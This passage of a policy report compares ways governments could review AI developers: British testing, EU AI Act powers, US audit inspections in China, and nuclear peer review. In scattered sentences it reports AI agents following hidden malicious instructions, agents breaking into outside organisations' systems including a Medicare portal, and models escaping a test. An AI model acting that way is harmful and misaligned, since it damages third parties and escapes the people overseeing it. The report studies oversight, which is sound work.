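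The AI Security Institute used this freedom to test the cyber abilities of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The models performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The gap helps governments estimate how long defenders have before anyone can download abilities that a few companies now control.

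CAISI tested three of DeepSeek's models in 2025. It found that agents built on one of them were about 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof of American superiority. Chinese developers had good reason to doubt that the test was neutral, and unlike a nuclear plant under IAEA review, they had no formal chance to correct mistakes in the findings.

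The method has two other drawbacks. It usually starts after release, when people may already have copies that nobody can recall. And the leading American models are closed, so without special permission AISI could examine them only as an ordinary customer, with every safeguard in place and subject to the company's terms of use.

| Route | Whose consent AISI needs | What it can examine |
|---|---|---|
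| Voluntary agreement | The developer and, in practice, the US government | Unreleased models, including versions customers cannot buy |
| Ordinary customer account | Only acceptance of the company's terms | The public version of a closed model |
| Downloaded weights | None beyond the terms of the licence | The model itself, with or without safeguards |
| The regulator MPs propose | The developer could not lawfully refuse in Britain, but the US could block exports | Models, and probably evidence for the company's safety claims |

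Testers can learn very little about a company from downloaded weights. A tester who finds that DeepSeek V4-Pro will help with a cyberattack cannot tell whether its developer knew, whether anyone objected to the release, or what the company does when one of its agents misbehaves. As with the Medicare breach, those facts are in the company's records and its staff's memories.

### A joint request from several institutes

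Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar institutes in ten other countries, including France and Japan, and note that Britain often helped set them up. An international network has connected such bodies since November 2024, with the United States among its founding members. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator.

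The members' first joint testing exercise used Meta's Llama 3.1, and the next used Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. All three models have downloadable weights, so the institutes could practise working together without negotiating for access.

Members of the network can write jointly to a closed developer to ask for a review. No treaty gives the network any powers, and a joint request cannot create a legal duty. If the developer refused, the members would have no more right to enter than AISI has alone.

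A joint request would still have advantages. The developer could deal with one team and one confidentiality agreement instead of answering a dozen governments. The team could test a model in more languages and include experts from countries whose systems the developer's agents had entered. Refusing ten governments would also attract more attention than refusing one, if the members were willing to announce the refusal. Britain's reluctance to comment on its own tests suggests that some members would be unwilling to do so.

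More members would also bring more difficulties. Each additional nationality could matter to US export officials, and a company worried about its secrets would have more people to vet. The members might agree only on a narrow set of tests. The network's experience is in measuring models, so even a successful request would probably not lead to interviews with engineers or a search of incident logs unless the members recruited people for that work.

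The US institute's participation would matter more than the number of signatures. Without it, Washington might see the request as the foreign interference McBride described. By joining, the US institute could act as a host state does in nuclear reviews, inviting foreign colleagues to examine an American developer that had agreed to take part. It has a practical reason to do so, since its budget is small and AISI has testers to lend. But the administration reportedly wants to see new models before the British do, which suggests that it would not readily share control.

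Britain's interests are mixed. It lobbied in the autumn to restore its access, which is more valuable if few other countries have it. But on 30 November, Burnham offered AISI's expertise to other countries. A country without its own testers might then ask AISI to examine a model on its behalf. AISI would need the developer's permission, and perhaps Washington's, to pass on confidential results.

Burnham also wants the G20 group of large economies, which Britain chairs in 2027, to agree that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. AISI is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the group's next meeting in Miami. If standards were agreed, a joint team could measure a company against them as well as the company's own policy. However, the United States is a G20 member, and President Trump has dismissed the need for international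 guardrails.

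## A regulator with a large market: the European Union and Claude Mythos

Unlike British testers, who depend on developers' goodwill, EU regulators have a legal right of access to AI models. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the rules on these models through its AI Office. It can fine a developer that refuses access, or keep the developer's model out of a market of about 450 million people. That year, EU officials most wanted to examine Anthropic's Claude Mythos, but Anthropic was not selling it in Europe.

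### Five months of talks

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and limited access to Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use the model to find and fix software flaws. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that Anthropic picked 12 American technology companies as its main partners and gave access to 40 other organisations it did not name. Politico contacted officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe. Only Germany's agency confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic about Mythos, and it had not been able to test the model, although Britain's AI Security Institute already had.

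Laura Caroli, a researcher who helped draft the AI Act, attributed the EU's exclusion to the limited release. Anthropic would have had binding duties if it had put the model on the European market. The Decoder puts more weight on expertise. The AI Office had more than 125 staff, but its rigid pay scales and slow hiring made it hard to recruit the kind of specialists who had earned the British institute early access.

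In early May, Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and representatives of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. According to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, the head of the AI Office, Lucilla Sioli, told a parliamentary committee on 6 May that her own talks with the company had not produced access to Mythos. She pointed out that Anthropic would come under her office's jurisdiction in August if it wanted to operate in the EU. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission would then make sure it got access if needed.

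OpenAI took advantage of the dispute. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who now works for the company, wrote to the Commission offering access to OpenAI's new model for finding and exploiting software flaws. He said the aim was to help Europe defend its institutions, utilities and infrastructure. The offer made Anthropic look less helpful than its competitor, which may have put more pressure on Anthropic than a law the Commission could not yet enforce.

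Commission officials were due in San Francisco on 28 May to ask Anthropic for access, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). That weekend Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June. Eleven days later, the US export order barred foreigners from the newest version, Mythos 5.

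On 1 July the Commission said that Anthropic's invitation had not yet led to "effective access" following the US order, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). The Commerce Department had withdrawn the order the day before, but ENISA did not get access until September. On 10 September Regnier confirmed that the agency had Mythos 5 and was testing it. ENISA would not get Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released to American organisations on 1 September.

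The export order lasted 18 days, so it explains only part of the delay of more than three months between Anthropic's offer and ENISA's first tests. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that the two sides disagreed for months about the type and scope of access, and that foreign institutions' position remained unclear even after the US government eased its restrictions. The Commission's new powers had been in force for five weeks when access came. They may have helped, but Regnier credited "constructive engagement" and mentioned no legal demand.

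### Defending networks is different from reviewing a developer

Project Glasswing partners use Mythos as a tool, so joining would not have given ENISA a safety review even if access had come in June. With access, ENISA could run Mythos on software that European hospitals or ministries rely on, find weaknesses and warn the people responsible before an attacker found them. It could also learn how dangerous a similar model would be in hostile hands.

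ENISA would learn very little about Anthropic itself from that work. In July, for example, the company disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations, and access to Mythos would not have shown ENISA how that happened.

ENISA also does not enforce the AI Act, but its results could be useful to the AI Office, which does. If ENISA found that Mythos could do something Anthropic's risk assessment had ruled out, the AI Office would have a reason to ask how the company had reached its conclusion.

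### What the Commission can demand

The AI Act gives the Commission several powers over companies that provide general-purpose models. Companies that provide the most capable models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", have extra duties.

Under Article 54, a provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before putting a model on the European market. The representative keeps the model's technical documentation available for the AI Office and answers its requests. The Commission can therefore write to someone within its jurisdiction, but the people who know what happened during a training run will usually still be in California.

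Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a provider for the documents that the Act requires it to keep, and for anything else the Commission needs to check compliance. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* advises providers of the most capable models to have incident records, risk assessments and cybersecurity documents ready for such scrutiny. A scientific panel of independent experts that advises the AI Office can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its work, according to RGPD's *Article 91*.

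**Evaluation (Article 92).** The Commission can test a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it ask for the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would reveal the evaluators' work. Transluce, by contrast, works on OpenAI's own devices.

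Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market temporarily without waiting for a full investigation. It can do this if there is a risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, and the provider appears at first sight to have broken the Act.

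Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, withholds information or gives misleading answers, ignores a requested measure, or refuses access for an evaluation.

These powers cover much of what a safety review would need, but Articles 91 and 92 do not expressly let the Commission interview engineers or enter a developer's offices. According to Mondaq, the AI Office does have such powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own model. An investigation of ChatGPT could therefore include interviews and an inspection of premises, while an investigation of its underlying model might have to rely on documents and tests. EU officials would still need American permission to inspect an office in San Francisco.

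| What a review team would want | How the Commission could get it |
|---|---|
| The model, its weights and source code | An evaluation under Article 92 |
| Incident records and risk assessments | A request under Article 91 |
| Internal messages about an incident | A request under Article 91, if they are necessary to check compliance |
| Interviews with staff | An inspection, for products such as chatbots; otherwise the company's agreement |
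| A visit to the company's US offices | The company's agreement and, in practice, the US government's |

### Before an evaluation can start

According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office must consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states, before it evaluates a model, and it needs one of two grounds. The first is to check whether the provider is complying with the Act, but only if the information the Office gathered under Article 91 was insufficient. The second is to investigate a systemic risk to the EU from one of the most capable models, particularly after a formal alert from the scientific panel. This second ground does not require an earlier request for information.

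To get access to the model, the Commission must then adopt a decision that explains the legal basis and the reasons, specifies the kind of access and the deadline, and warns of the possible fine. It may choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first, to ask about internal tests and safeguards.

The provider has no veto over the reviewers. The Commission can choose them from the scientific panel, from a list of experts who have answered a public call, or through ordinary public procurement. A provider that doubts their independence can only submit its objections. Under the agreements of autumn 2026, by contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own evaluators.

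However, the rules on independence could make it hard to find experienced people. The Commission has to consider any contract an expert has had with any model provider over at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo have learned how to work inside developers through agreements with those companies. These agreements would count against METR and Apollo, but would not automatically disqualify them.

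The implementing regulation's tests for choosing experts cover independence and the protection of secrets, but do not mention nationality. The scientific panel already includes Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI researcher, so the Commission could probably assemble an international team. But the team would work for the Commission and have to keep the developer's secrets, so Australia could not count on seeing the team's findings about an agent that had also broken into Australian systems.

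### How large a fine could be

The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the calculation is:

3% × €20 billion = €600 million

The €15 million figure matters only to providers with a turnover below €500 million.

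The calculation uses the previous year's turnover, which favours companies that are growing quickly. If the same developer's sales tripled to €60 billion in the year of the fine, €600 million would be only 1% of its current turnover. Such a company might rather pay than hand over its weights, especially if it feared that a leak would help a competitor. Article 101 also refers to "periodic penalty payments", which regulators use to make continued refusal more expensive, but it sets no rate for them.

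The Commission would have to send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The company could then appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A fine is therefore a slow way to get access, and the company might have replaced the model several times by the time a case ended.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office used its new powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. (Mondaq gives 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported them on the 26th.) Mätzler, whose firm acts as the European representative of model providers, writes that supervision had been very cooperative until then.

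The Commission sent more than 30 companies requests about copyright and training data, and sent some developers of the most advanced models separate requests about safety. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the recommendations, and how they monitor a model once the public is using it.

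The question about outside evaluators could affect the voluntary schemes, because a developer that must describe its external evaluations to a regulator has a reason to arrange meaningful ones. OpenAI published its terms for Apollo and Transluce about 12 weeks after these requests went out, but no recipient has said that the Commission was among its motives for opening up.

The Commission did not publish a list of recipients, but Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* names Anthropic and OpenAI among them. Each request was titled "Simple request for information", and Euractiv reports that a company would risk a fine for not replying only after ignoring a second request. Article 101 does not require a second request, so the Commission may have chosen to start gently.

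In October the inquiry became more closely linked to the summer's break-ins. Virkkunen called a meeting of the scientific panel on 9 October and discussed incidents involving agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A few days later, at a summit in Dublin, she said the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and model monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report, says the AI Office sent them to OpenAI and Anthropic because it considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient.

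It is unclear whether these were new requests or the August ones, which covered the same three subjects. Under the compliance ground in Article 92, the AI Office can order an evaluation only if the information it gathered through formal requests is insufficient. Gaps in the documents that the companies volunteered do not meet that condition, so the companies' answers to the formal requests will matter more.

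The Commission does not appear to have followed up with an evaluation or a fine yet. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, called the requests a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, told the news agency AFP that the AI Office has far too few staff for the risks involved (The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*). The same staff also handle copyright and ordinary AI products.

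Mätzler reports that the AI Office does at least have an online tool for whistleblowers now. An OpenAI engineer who is not on Apollo's list of approved employees could use it to report a problem directly to a regulator, although it is uncertain how much European law could protect someone employed in California.

### Models that stay inside the company

The Commission's powers depend on a provider putting a model on the EU market, but the summer's incidents mostly involved models under test. gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7* (2024) quotes a passage in the Act's preamble that excludes models used only for research, development and prototyping before their release. The rules apply once the company sells such a model in the EU.

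Under EU guidelines described by The Decoder, using a model internally counts as putting it on the market if that use is essential to a product or service in the EU or affects the rights of people there. The guidelines would probably cover a powerful model that a developer never sells but uses to decide which European customers' accounts to suspend. They would be much harder to apply to an agent that a company was only testing, as OpenAI was when its agent broke into the Medicare portal.

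The Commission interprets its powers broadly. It told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that a provider's duty to manage systemic risks runs from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Regnier said in October that the Commission could enforce the Act from the testing phase if a provider lost control of a model in a way that affected the EU market. A Commission official was more cautious. According to Punto Informatico, he said the Commission will not apply the rules to testing as such, but will apply them if a model gets out and affects the EU market, which he believed had happened with Hugging Face.

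Benifei and three other members of the European Parliament disagree, warning that the current rules do not cover research, testing or development. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus. He describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment when a product enters the market, and a model that escapes from a test has not been offered to anyone.

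The Commission has a stronger case when a developer later sells the same model in Europe. The developer's duties then plausibly cover how it trained and tested the model, and the Commission could ask for records from that period. The case is weaker for a model that never leaves the company, because the Commission would have to treat a break-in as a kind of market entry, and a court would probably have to decide the question.

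Even if the Commission won, it would gain power over such a model only after an accident, and only if it learned of the accident. In May, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. According to Soares, Brussels has admitted that OpenAI did not submit the report the AI Act required.

The rules on market entry could also discourage a company from sharing a model with Europe. The Act's definition covers models supplied for use in the EU in the course of business, even free of charge. Giving Mythos to ENISA, or to a European bank in Project Glasswing, might therefore have brought the model under the Act. A company could avoid the question by keeping its model in the United States, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, though not necessarily for this reason.

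### Refusing, leaving, or obeying another government

Exclusion is a serious threat to a developer that already sells products in Europe. If the company with a €20 billion turnover earned a quarter of it in the EU, it would lose €5 billion a year by leaving, more than eight times the maximum fine. It would probably rather pay the fine than leave, and would rather cooperate than do either unless it valued its secrets extremely highly.

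Exclusion is a less convincing threat against a model like Mythos. European officials wanted Mythos to protect their networks, and Anthropic was withholding it, so a ban would have made permanent the situation they were complaining about. Banning an existing product would also hurt the European companies that had built their services on it. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin notes that developers have a simpler way out, because they can say they have shut down the model in question and moved to another one.

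A company that left the EU could still be fined for an earlier breach. The Commission has five years from the end of the breach to impose a fine, and each step in its investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court. Collecting the fine would be much harder if the company had no staff, customers or bank accounts left in Europe, though the company would have a reason to pay if it hoped to return.

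The American government can weaken this leverage more thoroughly than a developer can. Suppose the Commission orders an evaluation of a model while a US order like the June one is in force. Giving European experts the model's weights would probably require an American licence, and sharing them without one could be a crime. If the company refused, the Commission could fine it. The company could argue that a fine for obeying its own government's law was disproportionate, and the Commission must consider proportionality when it sets the amount. A ban on sales in Europe would have almost no further effect, since the US order would already have stopped them.

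The Commission might do better to ask for incident records and documents showing who approved a release. An export order is less likely to cover these records, especially if the developer removes the technical details first.

An unnamed EU official quoted in the AFP report in The New Indian Express admitted that access to a model could be held up again. Investigations of American technology companies have already angered the US government, and President Trump firmly opposes regulating AI. If the Commission insisted on an evaluation that an American order forbade, it would be in a dispute with the US government as well as the developer. It could not settle the dispute with the US government by threatening the developer with a larger fine.

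## When the home state blocks a foreign reviewer: US inspections of Chinese auditors

American regulators spent more than a decade trying to inspect accounting firms in China, but the Chinese government would not let the firms open their files. The regulators gained full access only in 2022, after Congress threatened the firms' clients, about 200 Chinese companies with shares listed in the United States.

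### Auditors caught between two governments

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. It inspects the firms that audit US-listed companies, wherever those firms are based. Its inspectors pick a sample of a firm's audits and read the working papers, the files where auditors record what they checked and why they accepted a company's figures.

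The PCAOB works in more than 50 jurisdictions, but for years it could not carry out its inspections in mainland China and Hong Kong. In 2009, the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) restricted access to audit documents on national security grounds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022). The two sides signed a memorandum in 2013 and began a pilot inspection in 2016, which ended in deadlock because the PCAOB thought it was seeing too little. DLA Piper (2022) notes that Chinese authorities also invoked state secrets laws.

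Chinese auditors risked breaking Chinese law if they gave their audit papers to US regulators, and American law if they didn't. In 2012, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of the four largest accounting networks for withholding papers it wanted for fraud investigations. A judge ordered a six-month suspension, but it never took effect, and in 2015 the firms settled for $500,000 each. The PCAOB still could not inspect the firms properly, because the Chinese government, rather than the firms, was blocking access.

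### A trading ban for the auditors' clients

The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020 put pressure on the Chinese government instead. It works in three steps:

1. The PCAOB decides, at least once a year, whether it can inspect and investigate firms in a foreign jurisdiction "completely". If it cannot, because of a position that the authorities there have taken, it issues a formal determination.
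2. The SEC identifies the listed companies that use those firms as their auditors.
3. If the SEC identifies a company for three years in a row, it must ban trading in that company's shares in the United States.

A company with accurate accounts and a cooperative auditor could therefore lose its US listing because of a decision by the Chinese government. It could avoid this by hiring an auditor outside China, but that is difficult for a business whose staff, bank accounts and records are all in China.

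The PCAOB issued its first determinations in December 2021. It counted 15 firms in mainland China and Hong Kong that had recently signed audit reports for 191 public companies, with a combined worldwide value of about $1.9 trillion (PCAOB, 2021). If China kept refusing, the bans would begin in 2024.

Congress later shortened the period. When the two governments were negotiating in the summer of 2022, the Senate had already passed a bill to bring the bans forward to 2023. On 29 December that year, President Biden signed a spending law that cut the period from three years to two. The PCAOB had its access by then, so the change mainly gave China less time if it refused again.

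### What the two governments agreed

On 26 August 2022, the PCAOB signed a Statement of Protocol with the CSRC and China's finance ministry. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) on the agreement sets out what it had secured:

- The PCAOB alone chooses which firms, audits and potential violations to examine, without consulting the Chinese authorities.
- Inspectors can see complete working papers and keep the information they need.
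- They can interview, and take testimony from, everyone who worked on the audits they examine.

Inspectors could see unredacted sensitive information, but under "view only" procedures. The governments did not publish the agreement, reportedly at China's request, and they described it differently.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of audits | The PCAOB decides, without Chinese input | The two sides communicate in advance to plan inspections |
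| Interviews | Direct access to all the auditors involved | Chinese regulators take part |
| Documents | Complete, and the PCAOB can transfer what it needs | Chinese regulators obtain them and hand them over, subject to Chinese data laws |

The accounts are partly compatible, since the PCAOB could choose an audit by itself and then arrange dates and rooms with the CSRC. But the Congressional Research Service warned that Chinese officials could slow an inspection or limit what it found if they handled every document. China also required the inspectors to work from Hong Kong, which kept them away from the mainland firms. Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, said the proof would be "in the pudding", according to CFO Brew's *The US and China say they’ve reached agreement on audits* (2022).

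### Nine weeks in Hong Kong

The PCAOB selected two firms to inspect, KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Hong Kong. According to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) on the inspections, neither the firms nor the Chinese authorities learned of the choice until after the agreement was in place. The PCAOB deliberately picked kinds of audits that China had previously withheld, including audits of large state-owned companies and companies in sensitive industries.

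The PCAOB first selected five audits. For each firm, it then added one audit in which the firm had done part of the work for another lead auditor. On the first day of fieldwork, one of the firms disclosed new information, and the PCAOB added an eighth audit in response. Chinese officials could not have planned for that addition, so it is good evidence that the PCAOB controlled the selection.

More than 30 PCAOB staff worked in Hong Kong over nine weeks, from September to November. They read thousands of pages and asked for documents to be transferred twice, halfway through and at the end, to check that China would release them. Both transfers arrived on time. Enoch Yiu of the *South China Morning Post* reported that China had never before allowed audit records to leave the mainland for inspection. PCAOB investigators also took testimony from witnesses they had named in August, and the CSRC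 arranged for the witnesses to appear.

Chinese regulators also travelled to Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report in Lincoln Daily News, *Exclusive-China sends regulators to Hong Kong to assist U.S. audit* (2022). It was unclear whether they would attend every step of the inspections. A junior auditor might have been less candid with a government official in the room.

On 15 December 2022, the PCAOB concluded that China had not obstructed it and withdrew its determinations, which restarted the countdown to a trading ban for the listed companies. The PCAOB had some reason to be satisfied, because it was judging the success of its own agreement and a ban would have hurt American shareholders as well as Chinese companies. But the results support its conclusion. Its final reports, published in May 2023, found serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG audits and three of the four PwC audits.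 In each of these, the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Chinese officials would probably not have let the inspectors find such failures if they had been controlling what the inspectors saw.

Unlike an IAEA team, the PCAOB can also pressure firms to act on its findings. It publishes the deficiencies in individual audits without naming the clients, but it publishes weaknesses in a firm's quality controls only if the firm fails to correct them within a year.

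### Four years of inspections

The inspections continued and grew. Accounting Today's *PCAOB renews inspections in China as tensions mount* cites people familiar with the 2023 second round, who said it covered the audits of about a dozen companies, including Tencent Music and NetEase.

The PCAOB has also punished Chinese auditors. *Chair Williams Statement on the PCAOB's Enforcement Orders Against China-Based Firms* describes how Haoxin, a Chinese firm, approved Gridsum's accounts one day after the company hired it. Haoxin had relied mainly on the previous auditor's draft papers. The PCAOB barred the firm from taking new clients, barred four of its auditors from US audits and made it pay for an independent monitor.

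George Botic, then the PCAOB's acting chair, said in a September 2025 speech, published as *Financial Statement Auditors*, that inspectors had reported critical findings at every firm they had inspected in China and Hong Kong. He also pointed to a possible gap, because about 70 companies from mainland China had sold shares in the United States for the first time that year and most used auditors based outside China. The PCAOB can inspect those auditors without Beijing's help, but they may know less about the companies' operations in China.

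In February 2026, SEC chair Paul Atkins told senators that Chinese audits would be one of the main issues for the PCAOB's new members, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins* (2026). *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (Roland, 2026) reports that the new members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the 2022 agreement. Neither report gives evidence that China had broken it.

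The PCAOB's new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in mainland China in October 2026, the first visit there by a head of the agency. He watched his inspectors at work in Shanghai and met the head of the CSRC and a vice-minister of finance in Beijing, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). In 2022, inspectors had to stay in Hong Kong rather than work on the mainland.

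### Why the threat worked, and what it cost

Erica Williams said in *PCAOB Secures Complete Access to Inspect, Investigate Chinese Firms* that the access "was only possible because of the leverage Congress created". The timing supports her, since more than a decade of talks had failed without that leverage. China may have had other reasons to reassure foreign investors in 2022, when its economy was weak.

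The SEC's *PCAOB Agreement with China on Audit Inspections and Investigations* put the combined market value of the at-risk companies at $1 trillion to $2 trillion. They could list in Hong Kong or Shanghai instead, but the US stock market was 2.6 times the size of the Chinese and Hong Kong markets combined. The companies were Chinese, and many were prominent, so the government blocking the inspections would have to deal with much of the damage.

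The deadline was also fixed, because the SEC had to impose the ban once the PCAOB had made enough determinations. Chinese negotiators could not hope to persuade the SEC to wait another year. If China obstructs the PCAOB again, the PCAOB can make a new determination without waiting for its annual assessment.

China could meet the demand without giving up much. The PCAOB wanted certain auditors' working papers and interviews with the people who wrote them, as it does in dozens of other places. It inspects American firms too, so China could not easily claim that the rules singled it out. The CSRC could tell the Chinese public that the Americans were inspecting the auditors, not the listed companies.

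The threat of delisting hurt American investors too. Chinese shares in New York fell sharply in March 2022, when the SEC named the first companies at risk, and Americans held many of those shares. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Their departure may have made it easier for Beijing to sign, because the files on such companies were among the most sensitive.

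### If a government blocked a review of an AI developer

If the European Union copied the American law, it would ban anyone in the EU from selling a developer's models, or products built on them, once the developer's home government had blocked an EU evaluation for two years running. This would go beyond the AI Act's fines and market restrictions because the ban would apply automatically, in response to the government's conduct.

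A European ban would cost an American developer its European revenue, so it would probably lobby Washington to let the reviewers in. But the ban would be harder on its European customers than a trading ban would have been on American investors in Chinese shares, many of whom could have moved their money elsewhere. A hospital that has built its record-keeping around one model can't switch so easily, and it might have few good alternatives if Washington had blocked reviews of every American developer.

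The US government may also care less than China did about a foreign ban. Its own June 2026 export order imposed a similar loss on an American company for security reasons, though only for a few weeks.

Developers replace their models so often that a law with a two-year deadline would have to count refusals against the developer rather than a particular model. A six-month deadline would put more pressure on the home government but give European customers very little time to prepare.

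Auditors everywhere keep working papers, and professional standards govern what goes in them. AI developers have no equivalent standard file, so a review team might ask for anything from incident logs to model weights, and the US government could see much of that as a security risk. A government harmed by a particular incident could ask for less. Australia, for example, might request only the logs of the agent that entered the Medicare portal and the records of who decided when to disclose the breach. That request would be much closer to what China accepted, and the United States would find it harder to describe as a threat to national security.

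**Ways around the rule.** Just as some companies hire auditors outside China, a developer could avoid a ban based on its location by licensing its model to a cloud company in a third country, which would sell it in Europe. To prevent this, the ban would have to cover the model no matter which company sold it, as the American law covers companies based on which auditor they use.

### Who could threaten the United States or China

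The European Union comes closest to being able to make a comparable threat against the United States, because American developers want to sell there. But the EU relies heavily on American technology, and the US government could respond with tariffs or by keeping the newest models in the US. Britain and Australia have the same dependence and much smaller markets. They might do better by acting with the EU, Japan and others, although each would be tempted to make a separate deal for early access to models.

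American developers can't do without the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, or the factories in Taiwan that produce most of those chips. Cutting off either supply would do far more damage than losing European sales, so a threat to do it over a dispute about incident logs would be hard to believe. Taiwan also depends on American weapons, and ASML's machines contain American parts.

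The United States could again use access to its stock market as leverage, but only against some Chinese developers. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, has long been listed in New York, so Congress could in principle make its listing depend on a safety review. Delisting would hurt Alibaba less than a company listed only in New York, because its shares also trade in Hong Kong. The threat would not affect DeepSeek, which has no US listing. A ban on using DeepSeek's models would be difficult to enforce because people can download the weights.

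The United States could instead offer advanced chips in exchange for access. But it has restricted their sale to China for years, and Chinese companies have been working to replace them, so the offer may be worth less than it once was. China described the 2022 agreement as "reciprocal" and might demand the same access in return. If American reviewers wanted to read Alibaba's incident logs, Beijing could reasonably ask to see OpenAI's.

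## Industry bodies: nuclear operators' peer reviews and the Frontier Model Forum

Companies can also pressure one another without waiting for governments to agree. Nuclear operators have reviewed each other's plants since 1980, through industry bodies that nearly all of them belong to. In the United States, an operator that ignores the findings may have to answer to other operators, its insurer and eventually its regulator. The Frontier Model Forum, the main industry body for frontier AI, has no such system, though three of its members are planning an organisation that might have one.

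### Two accidents

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A valve had stuck open, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. The same kind of valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there recovered in time. Nobody had made sure that the people running Three Mile Island knew about that incident.

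American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December to evaluate plants, share lessons from incidents and accredit training. They also wanted to protect themselves, because another accident could have turned the public against every reactor in the country. Even a well-run company therefore had an interest in how the worst-run one behaved. The title of political scientist Joseph Rees's 1994 book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to this shared risk.

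The explosion at Chernobyl in 1986 led nuclear operators in the rest of the world to apply the same reasoning. In May 1989, about 140 delegates from 29 countries met in Moscow to found the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), according to the encyclopedia entry *World Association of Nuclear Operators*. The hosts were the chairman of Britain's largest utility and the Soviet minister of atomic energy.

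### What WANO members agree to

An operator that belongs to WANO has already agreed to reviews, so nobody has to invite the team each time. WANO carried out its first peer review in Hungary in 1992, but its members did not make reviews mandatory until 2006. According to the IAEA's *Operators*, every organisation that runs a nuclear power plant is a member, so operators cannot easily avoid reviews by staying outside WANO.

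The home government has no formal part in nuclear operators' peer reviews. It does not forward a request, as it does for an IAEA OSART mission, and has no automatic right to the report. It could still stop a review by refusing visas or site access.

After the Fukushima accident, WANO moved to reviewing plants every four years, with a follow-up after two years. WANO's *2014 Year-End Highlights Report* counts 46 reviews of operating plants that year, several times the number of OSART missions. WANO also reviews companies' head offices. Between visits, operators now send WANO quarterly data on about 60 indicators, such as whether a plant's maintenance backlog is growing, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative*.

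The reviewers are mostly practitioners from other plants, often in other countries, and work much like an OSART team. They compare the plant with the industry's best practice rather than the legal minimum. They do not evaluate the plant's design (Nuclear Plant Journal, 2018), although they look at general information about it. Such a review would probably not have established whether the sea wall at Fukushima was high enough.

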